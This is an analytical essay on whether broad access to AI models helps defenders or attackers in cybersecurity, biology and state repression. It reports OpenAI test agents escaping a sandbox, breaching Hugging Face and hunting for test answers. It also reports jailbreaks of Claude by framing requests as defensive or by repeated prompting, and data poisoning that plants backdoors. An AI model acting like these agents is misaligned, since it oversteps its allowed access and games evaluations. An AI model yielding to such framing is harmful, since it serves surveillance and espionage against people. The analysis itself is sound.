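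There is little sign so far that attackers have taken advantage of the backlog. According to Epoch AI, 21 large organisations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the security researcher Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of flaws attackers exploited was not growing year over year in the first half of 2026. He took this as a sign of hype. It is good news for defenders, although only selected organisations had the strongest models for most of that period, and a count of exploited flaws doesn't show how much damage each one caused.

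The organisations most at risk are those that never get round to defending themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them "trailing-edge" organisations and points out that the eventual advantage Garfinkel and Dafoe predict for defenders depends on companies investing in defence. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose heavy restrictions, agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are in real danger. A hospital, for example, can't switch off its equipment whenever an update arrives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can be good for security overall but, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), holds that success depends on defenders adopting AI at least as quickly as attackers do.

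Better tools may make defence cheaper. *Certifying Ghosts* describes tests in which a small model, which an organisation can run on its own computers, protected systems as well as a frontier model and detected the attacker ten times faster in one complex scenario. If that holds outside the laboratory, a hospital would not need the most powerful AI to defend itself. It would still need people to install the model, respond to its warnings and update the machines, and open access alone doesn't provide them. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for such work, and to reward people who report flaws in the systems of organisations that can't afford to offer rewards themselves.

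### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models, discovered while under attack that AI safeguards can also hinder defenders. AI agents broke into its systems, stole login credentials and spent a weekend moving through its internal network. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking ability. They had escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and were looking for answers to the test.

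Hugging Face did not know this at first. Its monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real threats among everyday alerts, detected the break-in. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first gave the log to leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

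The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face would have expected it to take days without AI.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, which also quotes Delangue, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik said that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. An analyst, Shrenik Kothari, replied that companies should keep safeguards but give different users different levels of access.

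The case shows that safeguards can fail the people they are meant to protect while they are responding to an attack, and that an open-weight model can fill the gap. Olejnik's point is hard to dispute for any task that a freely available model does well. But one case cannot show how often this happens, or how much worse the outcome would have been without GLM 5.2. CNA's headline credits the Chinese model with a role in stopping the agent, but Hugging Face says it used the model to analyse the intrusion after detecting it.

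Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had AI specialists and its own computing power. A school with neither could not have done the same. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has an interest in the conclusion he drew. The company was more cautious in its own report, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures". Trusted access would have been another solution. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme for vetted users within days, but a company needs that approval before an attack.

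The attackers were also unusual, since they were a leading AI company's own agents and one of the models was a prototype the public had never been able to use. Limiting public access would not have prevented this attack.

### Can defenders keep up in biology?

Amodei fears that attackers may have the advantage in biology. In his July 2026 post on open-weight models, he rejected the claim in the companies' open letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable enough model could let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. He presents this as a concern that safety tests should examine before a model's release, not as an established fact.

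Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their analysis of missiles suggests why he might be right. Suppose a ship's defences stop nine out of ten missiles. If ten are fired, one gets through. If attacker and defender both have ten times as many, ten get through. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender can never close off every route to the ship. Biology looks more like missile defence than like software, because patching a software flaw removes it, while a vaccine against one virus usually doesn't protect against an unrelated one.

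A better model may not help defenders much either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

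Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society can defend itself at each practical step an attacker still has to take. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. Screening is a strong answer to Amodei's point about speed because it can stop an attack before anyone needs a cure. It also works whichever AI model the attacker used.

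Screening of synthetic DNA purchases currently has large gaps. The United States announced its first binding screening rules on 5 November 2026. Wang (2026) explains in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, that researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. Suppliers have until late 2027 to comply fully, and people without federal funding are exempt. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thinks a determined attacker could still get round it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not cover machines already in use, and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen.

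Congress could extend the screening rules to everyone, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends, but many suppliers are outside American jurisdiction. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which warns that a single lax supplier can defeat the system. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of known dangers are an increasingly inadequate defence when people can use AI to design organisms that are on no list.

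Screening also restricts access, but to DNA instead of AI. It affects far fewer people than restricting chatbots would, which is a good reason to try it first.

If an attack gets past the screening, early detection becomes very valuable. If infections double every three days, for example, detecting the outbreak 12 days sooner means that one-sixteenth as many people are infected when it is found. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2025 study of one way to get earlier warnings, which is to test wastewater from passenger aircraft. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, outbreak detection in the United States "remains too reactive". The value of an early warning also depends on what people can do in response.

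Protective equipment could help at that point. A well-fitting respirator mask filters particles out of the air whether or not anyone has identified the virus on them, so governments can stockpile masks years before an attack. This largely removes the attacker's advantage in speed, at least for airborne diseases. The practical problem is supply. Hospitals in rich countries ran short of masks within weeks in early 2020, and the workers who keep water, power and food supplies running would need them too.

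Amodei's argument is strongest on vaccines, though he overstates it a little. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says the new mRNA vaccines were developed ten times faster than any earlier vaccine. That is too generous, since the mumps vaccine took about four years in the 1960s, but the mRNA vaccines still set a record. "Multi-year" is fair if it means the time needed to vaccinate most of the world.

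Better AI might not have shortened that year by much. Scientists designed Moderna's vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the remaining time went to trials and production. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up the design of treatments but still identifies testing, manufacturing and supply chains as limits. It recommends keeping a network of factories ready for a crisis, which giving everyone a powerful model would not provide.

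Amodei is therefore probably right that a cure would arrive much later than the attack. He is less convincing about defence as a whole, because screening, monitoring and masks don't have to wait for a cure. But they have to be in place before an attack, and they are now patchy. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other preparations, which would also help against natural pandemics.

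### Why it matters how long defenders take

Even where defenders win in the end, attackers can do great harm during the transition. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds ten a year and defenders fix everything they find, attackers have nothing left to use after ten years. Before then, they have some usable flaws every year, including 25 in the fifth.

If defenders get a two-year head start, attackers never have more than 16 usable flaws, about a third fewer than without it, and they run out two years sooner. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, and more generally for letting defenders go first during the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. It supports only a temporary restriction, and only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Anthropic describes the present, when AI finds flaws quickly and people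 fix them slowly, as a risky interim period.

The harm done before defenders catch up also differs by field. After most cyberattacks, a company can restore its systems and fix the flaw, although it can't make stolen records private again, and some attacks on hospitals may cost lives. Society has learned a lot about security from such attacks, but a pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone learned anything from it. Vaccines for a new virus may one day be ready in weeks, and models too dangerous to release now might then be safe to share. If a developer publishes the weights before then, attackers will have the model while vaccines still take longer to develop.

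## Does wide access help governments that abuse power?

The attackers discussed so far have mostly been individuals and criminal groups. People who argue from distrust usually include governments too, and governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. But some governments can build their own powerful models and others can't, so it isn't obvious what governments gain from wide access.

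### The people a repressive government needs

A dictator can't watch, question and arrest a whole population alone. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Such people cost money, and they can refuse orders. In December 1989 much of the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, who lost power within days.

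Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) suggests that a ruler who could automate both monitoring and force would no longer need a large police force or militia, and so would not have to buy its loyalty. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that Amodei, in his January 2026 essay, said autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda personalised over years, and AI advice on strategy.

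Governments already use AI for surveillance. In the September 2026 report that described the biology cases, Anthropic also said that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office. That office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians and exiled Tibetan Buddhists, and its files had a section for anything officials could use as leverage. In Iran, an organisation tied to the security services claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to help analyse about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts.

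AI can also replace rare skills. An operator who apparently worked for Chinese state security and knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect, hoping to pay them to report on Uyghur military units. Claude did the work of a recruiter who knew the dialect, but the operator still needed people to act as informers.

Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. Cheaper surveillance still matters a great deal, because a police force that could afford to watch only prominent dissidents may now be able to watch their readers too.

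### Does cheap surveillance work?

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will not give dictators the control they hope for, because dissidents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they waste time and make enemies, but if they raise the threshold, they miss real opponents. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

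The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to finding unknown opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when police already have a name or a face. Checking 10,000 false alarms is also easier if AI can do some of it, and some governments care little whether they punish innocent people.

According to one account of Iran, AI cameras that looked for women without a hijab did not stop women from defying the dress code, or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It still depended on men who were willing to shoot, a limit that autonomous weapons could remove.

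### Propaganda, hacking and war

Convincing propaganda used to require many writers who knew their audience. Anthropic found one person using Claude to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and linked the campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

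Espionage requires skilled hackers, who are scarce. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and tricked Claude into helping by presenting the work as defensive. Claude then did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The hackers broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret. China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making the claim without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

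Armies need trained operators and staff officers, and AI could let a few of them direct many machines. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what AI the Chinese army wants, using thousands of requests for proposals that the army published in 2023 and 2024. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes later requests, in which military units asked for systems that use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles, support "psychological attack" and train for cyber operations.

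*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. These requests don't show that the tools work, and some Chinese military researchers complained that one DeepSeek model assigned targets too aggressively. Police uses were mostly pilots, and local forces still relied heavily on manpower.

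Military superiority also differs from the other abuses because it depends on what rival states have. A government can repress its own people with a model well behind the best, but it can't use such a model to dominate other great powers.

### Three ways for a state to get AI

China trains models close to the frontier, so its army can use them whether or not the public can. The Chinese government could presumably get DeepSeek's weights even if the company stopped publishing them. Foreign open-weight models have helped China. In 2024 researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2, according to The Japan Times (2024). But the army can now choose from domestic models. Taipei Times (2025) reported that, of the 2025 army tenders Reuters saw, a dozen indicated the use of DeepSeek models and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

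Mali is a clearer case of a government gaining from wide access. Anthropic reports that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The service can request a file on any phone number without presenting the court order that Malian law requires for some records. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

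Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept running because it uses models installed on local computers. Anthropic doesn't name the models, but they are presumably open-weight, since developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights. Russia's CopyCop propaganda network also runs models on its own machines, in its case uncensored versions of Llama 3, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*.

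A government can also open accounts with a foreign company. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units. One unit had built a browser extension that secretly collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests to build surveillance software. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, then wrote it after further prompting and named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

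| How the state gets AI | Documented case | What wide access adds | What could hinder the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trains frontier models | Chinese army requests for DeepSeek-based systems | Little, unless foreign open-weight models are better than its own | Limits on chips and distillation |
| It runs open-weight models made by others | Mali's surveillance platform, which probably uses them | A capable model that it could not have built, and that nobody can withdraw | Keeping such models closed, though not for copies already downloaded |
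| It uses closed models through ordinary accounts | The hacking campaign of 2025; Iran's surveillance units | Often a stronger model, until the developer notices | Identity checks, monitoring and bans |

One state can do all three, as China has. Closing one route may also push a government towards another. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen some users move to open models after its safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

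It is hard to say how much wide access has hurt Malians, because their government might have bought a similar system anyway. By 2023, journalists had already found a company called S2T marketing surveillance technology. But in 2026 Anthropic caught an operation linked to S2T using Claude, so wide access may also make commercial surveillance products better and cheaper.

Wide access could also help a government's opponents, though perhaps less than it helps the government. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) doubts that Chinese dissidents could do much with open-weight models. The most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to reach a large audience would still have to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users. He thinks this is one reason Beijing has let companies keep publishing weights.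 Dissidents abroad or in less closely monitored countries may benefit more.

### Amodei's ranking of the dangers

In his July 2026 post, Amodei ranks abuse by governments above misuse by individuals. He mainly fears that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression on their own people. He considers it "irrelevant" to this danger whether the models have open weights. His second concern is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that escape human control, and he thinks open weights may well raise those risks.

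He rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models because it would address neither danger. The Chinese army would still have the models, and few terrorists are legitimate American businesses. He asks for three other measures:

1. **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling. Training a stronger model takes more computing power, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself.
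2. **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Copying abilities from American models lets Chinese companies achieve more with fewer chips, which partly defeats the first measure.
3. **Mandatory safety testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The first measure is aimed mainly at governments. The third, testing before release, is aimed mainly at individuals and would do nothing about a model that a state trains in secret for its army. The second, on distillation, addresses Amodei's main fear less directly than it seems to. He thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it, so distillation alone can't produce the superiority he fears. It could still matter, because a state that is only months behind needs less luck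 to overtake.

Amodei is right about open weights if the danger is that China will pull ahead. He is less convincing about repression, because Mali did not need a better model than America's. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI by the American think tank CNAS, distinguishes direct use by the Chinese state from the spread of Chinese models through open release and low prices. It recommends judging these models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. By that standard, open weights are relevant to repression in countries that can't train a frontier model.

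### Objections to Amodei's measures

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of open-weight models to protect itself from cheaper competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Their suspicion is reasonable because limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, though Amodei opposes a ban that would have protected his company. His claims should be checked carefully, but the suspicion alone doesn't justify dismissing them.

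The Decoder also reports two objections to the measures themselves. The first is that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, and the second is that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's chip industry grow. Amodei partly answers the first objection by targeting only industrial-scale distillation.

The evidence on chips is mixed. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of Chinese army requests for advanced American-designed hardware, including one in 2025 for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. So the army wants this hardware, though public documents can't show how much it gets. Many requests also required Chinese technology, and the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips.

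China seems to be trying to build its own chips even when it can buy American ones. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, while China tries to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If China is pursuing its own chips even when it can buy American ones, controls may add to its motivation, but lifting them would not make it give up.

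Another objection is that Amodei doesn't act as though he believed his own warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that he worries about takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic. It also calls his policy proposals too timid for the catastrophes he predicts. These criticisms are awkward for someone who ranks authoritarian governments first among his concerns, but they suggest that he should do more about them.

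In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critic objects to Amodei's belief that Anthropic should help the US government with weapons technology. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China, and the critic finds this a strange reason to arm another country. Chip controls at least offer the Chinese people some protection, if the controls delay the tools their government uses against them.

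### Can rival states agree to keep AI from terrorists?

States that distrust each other may still agree that terrorists are a threat. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection from an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, Chan argues that the United States and China are both vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks by groups that neither controls. He proposes common safety guidelines so that attackers can't just choose the country with less strict models. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up a hotline in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack look like it came from another.

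Zheng Lefeng, a contributor from the Chinese side, thinks this is easier than most arms control because neither country would have to limit its own AI. He compares it to nuclear nonproliferation, in which rival powers controlled dangerous materials, required every government to police its own territory, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He admits that controlling materials does not transfer well to AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. Other countries would also have to join, or attackers would go to the country with the weakest controls. Michael O'Hanlon, from the American side, adds that AI and biology are harder to inspect than nuclear weapons because computers and laboratories do not occupy large, distinctive buildings. Qi Haotian warns that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries, and prefers to start with specific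 dangers such as biological misuse.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that China's account of the talks quotes Xi as saying the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. If both sides kept to it, that agreement would preserve one of the human limits on war. But Chris McGuire, a former US national security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

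Sharing information about dangerous users has a drawback that the dialogue papers don't address. In the surveillance cases that Anthropic disclosed, Chinese security officials used Claude to write reports that treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. If an American company passed on the names of people whom such officials consider dangerous, cooperation meant to stop terrorists could help the officials repress activists. Qi's narrow approach would reduce this risk, because it is harder to accuse a human rights group of designing a virus than of spreading extremism.

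### One argument or two?

Abuse of AI by individuals and abuse by states require separate arguments, though people often cite them together as a reason to restrict access. The minority argument depends on there being a huge number of unknown people, very few of whom are dangerous. There are only about 200 states, many of them already abuse their power, and most of those are well known, so it doesn't take a formula to show that at least one government will misuse AI.

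Misuse by governments and misuse by individuals also call for different remedies. Vetting and filters don't stop a government that trains its own models, and limits on chips do little to stop a person who needs only an account or a download. Restrictions on individuals rely on governments to enforce them, including some that might misuse AI themselves. Democracies and AI companies could also abuse the power to decide who gets access.

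These are separate arguments, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other. They overlap for governments like Mali's, which can't build a frontier model and so depend on access much as an individual does. Someone who worries mainly about such governments has a reason to keep the most capable models closed and to monitor how people use them. If the main worry is China's military power, there is a reason to limit chips but hardly any reason to stop the public from using AI.

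## What is gained when everyone has access, and who loses when access is cut?

Restricting AI mostly takes benefits away from people who would never have harmed anyone. Premise 6 of the argument from distrust is that avoiding the harm is worth more than everything lost through the restriction. To test that, we need to know what AI does for ordinary users and how much of it a particular restriction would take away. For example, people would lose different things under a ban on open-weight models than under a rule that only vetted users may have the best hacking model.

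Advocates of wide access say AI helps people work, learn and do research. They expect competition between many suppliers to lower prices. People who can run a model themselves keep control of their data and can study how the model behaves. Advocates also think people who have done nothing wrong should not need permission to use a tool.

### What have studies measured?

Some of the benefits are well documented. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained the most, and the best gained little.

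A trial in Sierra Leone found the opposite pattern among students. In *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026), Google and its partner randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 students, to ordinary lessons or to lessons that included Google's Gemini model. For eight weeks, teachers in the Gemini classes used it in about half their lessons, with students working in pairs. An outside company scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

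The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. The estimated gain was about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below. Some of the gain may have come from the tablets and computers, or from their novelty.

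An earlier trial in Turkey was less encouraging. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), had nearly a thousand high-school students practise mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Many had simply asked the chatbot for answers. Students with the hint-giving version did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

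Access to an AI tutor is probably not enough for students to learn from it. The teachers in Sierra Leone had a day's training, planned each lesson around Gemini and led a discussion afterwards, and their students averaged about 15 hours of use. Anyone estimating the harm from a restriction shouldn't assume that everyone who loses a tutor would have learned from it.

AlphaFold 2 is an example of what wide access can do in science. Google DeepMind published the model, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2021. By 2024, when two of its makers won a Nobel Prize, more than two million people in 190 countries had used it, according to the prize announcement. Hardly any of them could have built such a model themselves.

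### The letter on open weights

The best-known recent argument for access is the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July 2026. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes it as an effort to prevent government restrictions while the White House debated how to respond to Chinese models. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

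The first version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French AI company Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation. By August, Microsoft's copy listed about 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied with his own proposals, which did not include a ban.

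Most of the letter's claims are economic. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They say competition spreads the gains from AI, and customers who hold the weights can't be locked in to one supplier. They also think America will lead in AI only if the technology spreads through its factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms.

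On safety, they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

The signatories give no measurements for either kind of claim. The economic claims are fairly easy to believe, because a company clearly saves money by not training its own model. The safety claims are harder to assess. The case for giving defenders access is strongest in cybersecurity and weakest in biology, which the letter does not discuss. Even in cybersecurity, attackers also benefit. A November report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and a second committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The attacker reportedly used an open-source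 hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek.

The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In response, it proposes tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for fraud, where harms are frequent and each is limited, but it would be a poor rule for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm might be millions of deaths.

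Meta, one of the letter's first signatories, had already decided that not every model should be open. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the company's Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release "in its current form". Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's high-risk threshold. This suggests that Meta did not wait for demonstrated harm before keeping the model closed. The decision is consistent with the letter, since a company can keep a model closed while opposing a law that would force it to.

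### Who profits from openness?

Many of the signatories would make money from open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that wider adoption of capable models, open or closed, raises demand for the company's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. Many signatories also want to weaken the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Others are customers, such as the food delivery company DoorDash, which signed later and was one of three companies the House committees questioned about why American businesses adopt Chinese models.

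OpenAI signed a letter in favour of open weights, but The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut both companies' prices.

These interests are a reason to check the signatories' claims, especially those about safety, but they don't make the claims false. For example, a company can be right that competition lowers chatbot prices even if it profits from the lower prices.

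### Are open models really cheaper?

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and at what price. Once the weights are public, any company with enough servers can offer the same model, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives this as the reason Chinese models win customers mainly on price.

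Subsidies also account for some of the low price. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, with support from state investment funds and subsidised computing. Some have also saved money by distilling American models. Customers benefit whatever the cause, but prices could rise if the subsidies end. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

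Developers have adopted these models quickly. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones 36.5%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled close to 60% by the summer of 2026.

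That figure greatly overstates open-weight models' share of all AI use. OpenRouter's data excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and its customers are developers who can easily switch to something cheaper. The figures show that many people choose open-weight models when they have a choice, but not how much they benefit from them.

### What can a closed service replace?

The students in Sierra Leone used a closed model, and the customer-support agents used an assistant built on one, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped either group. Much of the benefit of AI therefore depends on someone offering the public access to a good model, paid or free, rather than on people being able to download it.

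| Benefit | Closed service available to everyone | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Help with work and study | Yes, except where safeguards block a request | Yes, if a company hosts the model or the user has the hardware |
| Lower prices | Rival developers compete | Companies also compete to host the same model |
| Control over data | The user has to trust the provider's promises | Data can stay on the user's own machines |
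| Secure access | The developer or a government can end it | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy |
| Independent study | Outsiders can test the model's answers | Outsiders can also examine its weights and repeat a test on an unchanged copy |

Control over data matters most to organisations that handle secrets. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) describes how the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, an open Swiss model, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the frontier in general ability, but the adapted version translated these documents better than one of Meta's models. Running a model locally also avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites electric cars and rescue drones, which can't wait for an answer or rely on a connection.

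Independent testers have already found faults in open models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to the Manhattan Institute. DeepSeek's models did this even when the testers ran downloaded weights, so the bias was in the models rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website. The security company CrowdStrike, one of the letter's first signatories, found that mentioning topics such as Tibet made one DeepSeek model up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws.

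Supporters of open weights sometimes exaggerate what scrutiny can achieve. Brookings argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads a web browser's source code. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have shown that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can give a model a hidden flaw triggered by a particular phrase. Having the weights helps researchers look for such flaws, but it doesn't let them prove there are none.

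### Who loses most?

Large companies would probably lose the least from a restriction, because they can afford to apply for trusted access, negotiate with a developer or train their own models. A start-up with five employees may have nobody to handle an application, and if its product depends on a cheap open model, a ban on such models could put it out of business.

Few universities can afford to train a model near the frontier, so their researchers depend on models that others release. If they study a closed model, its developer can change or retire it before anyone repeats the experiment. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke expects start-ups and research institutions around the world to suffer more than China's own AI industry if Beijing cuts off its open models.

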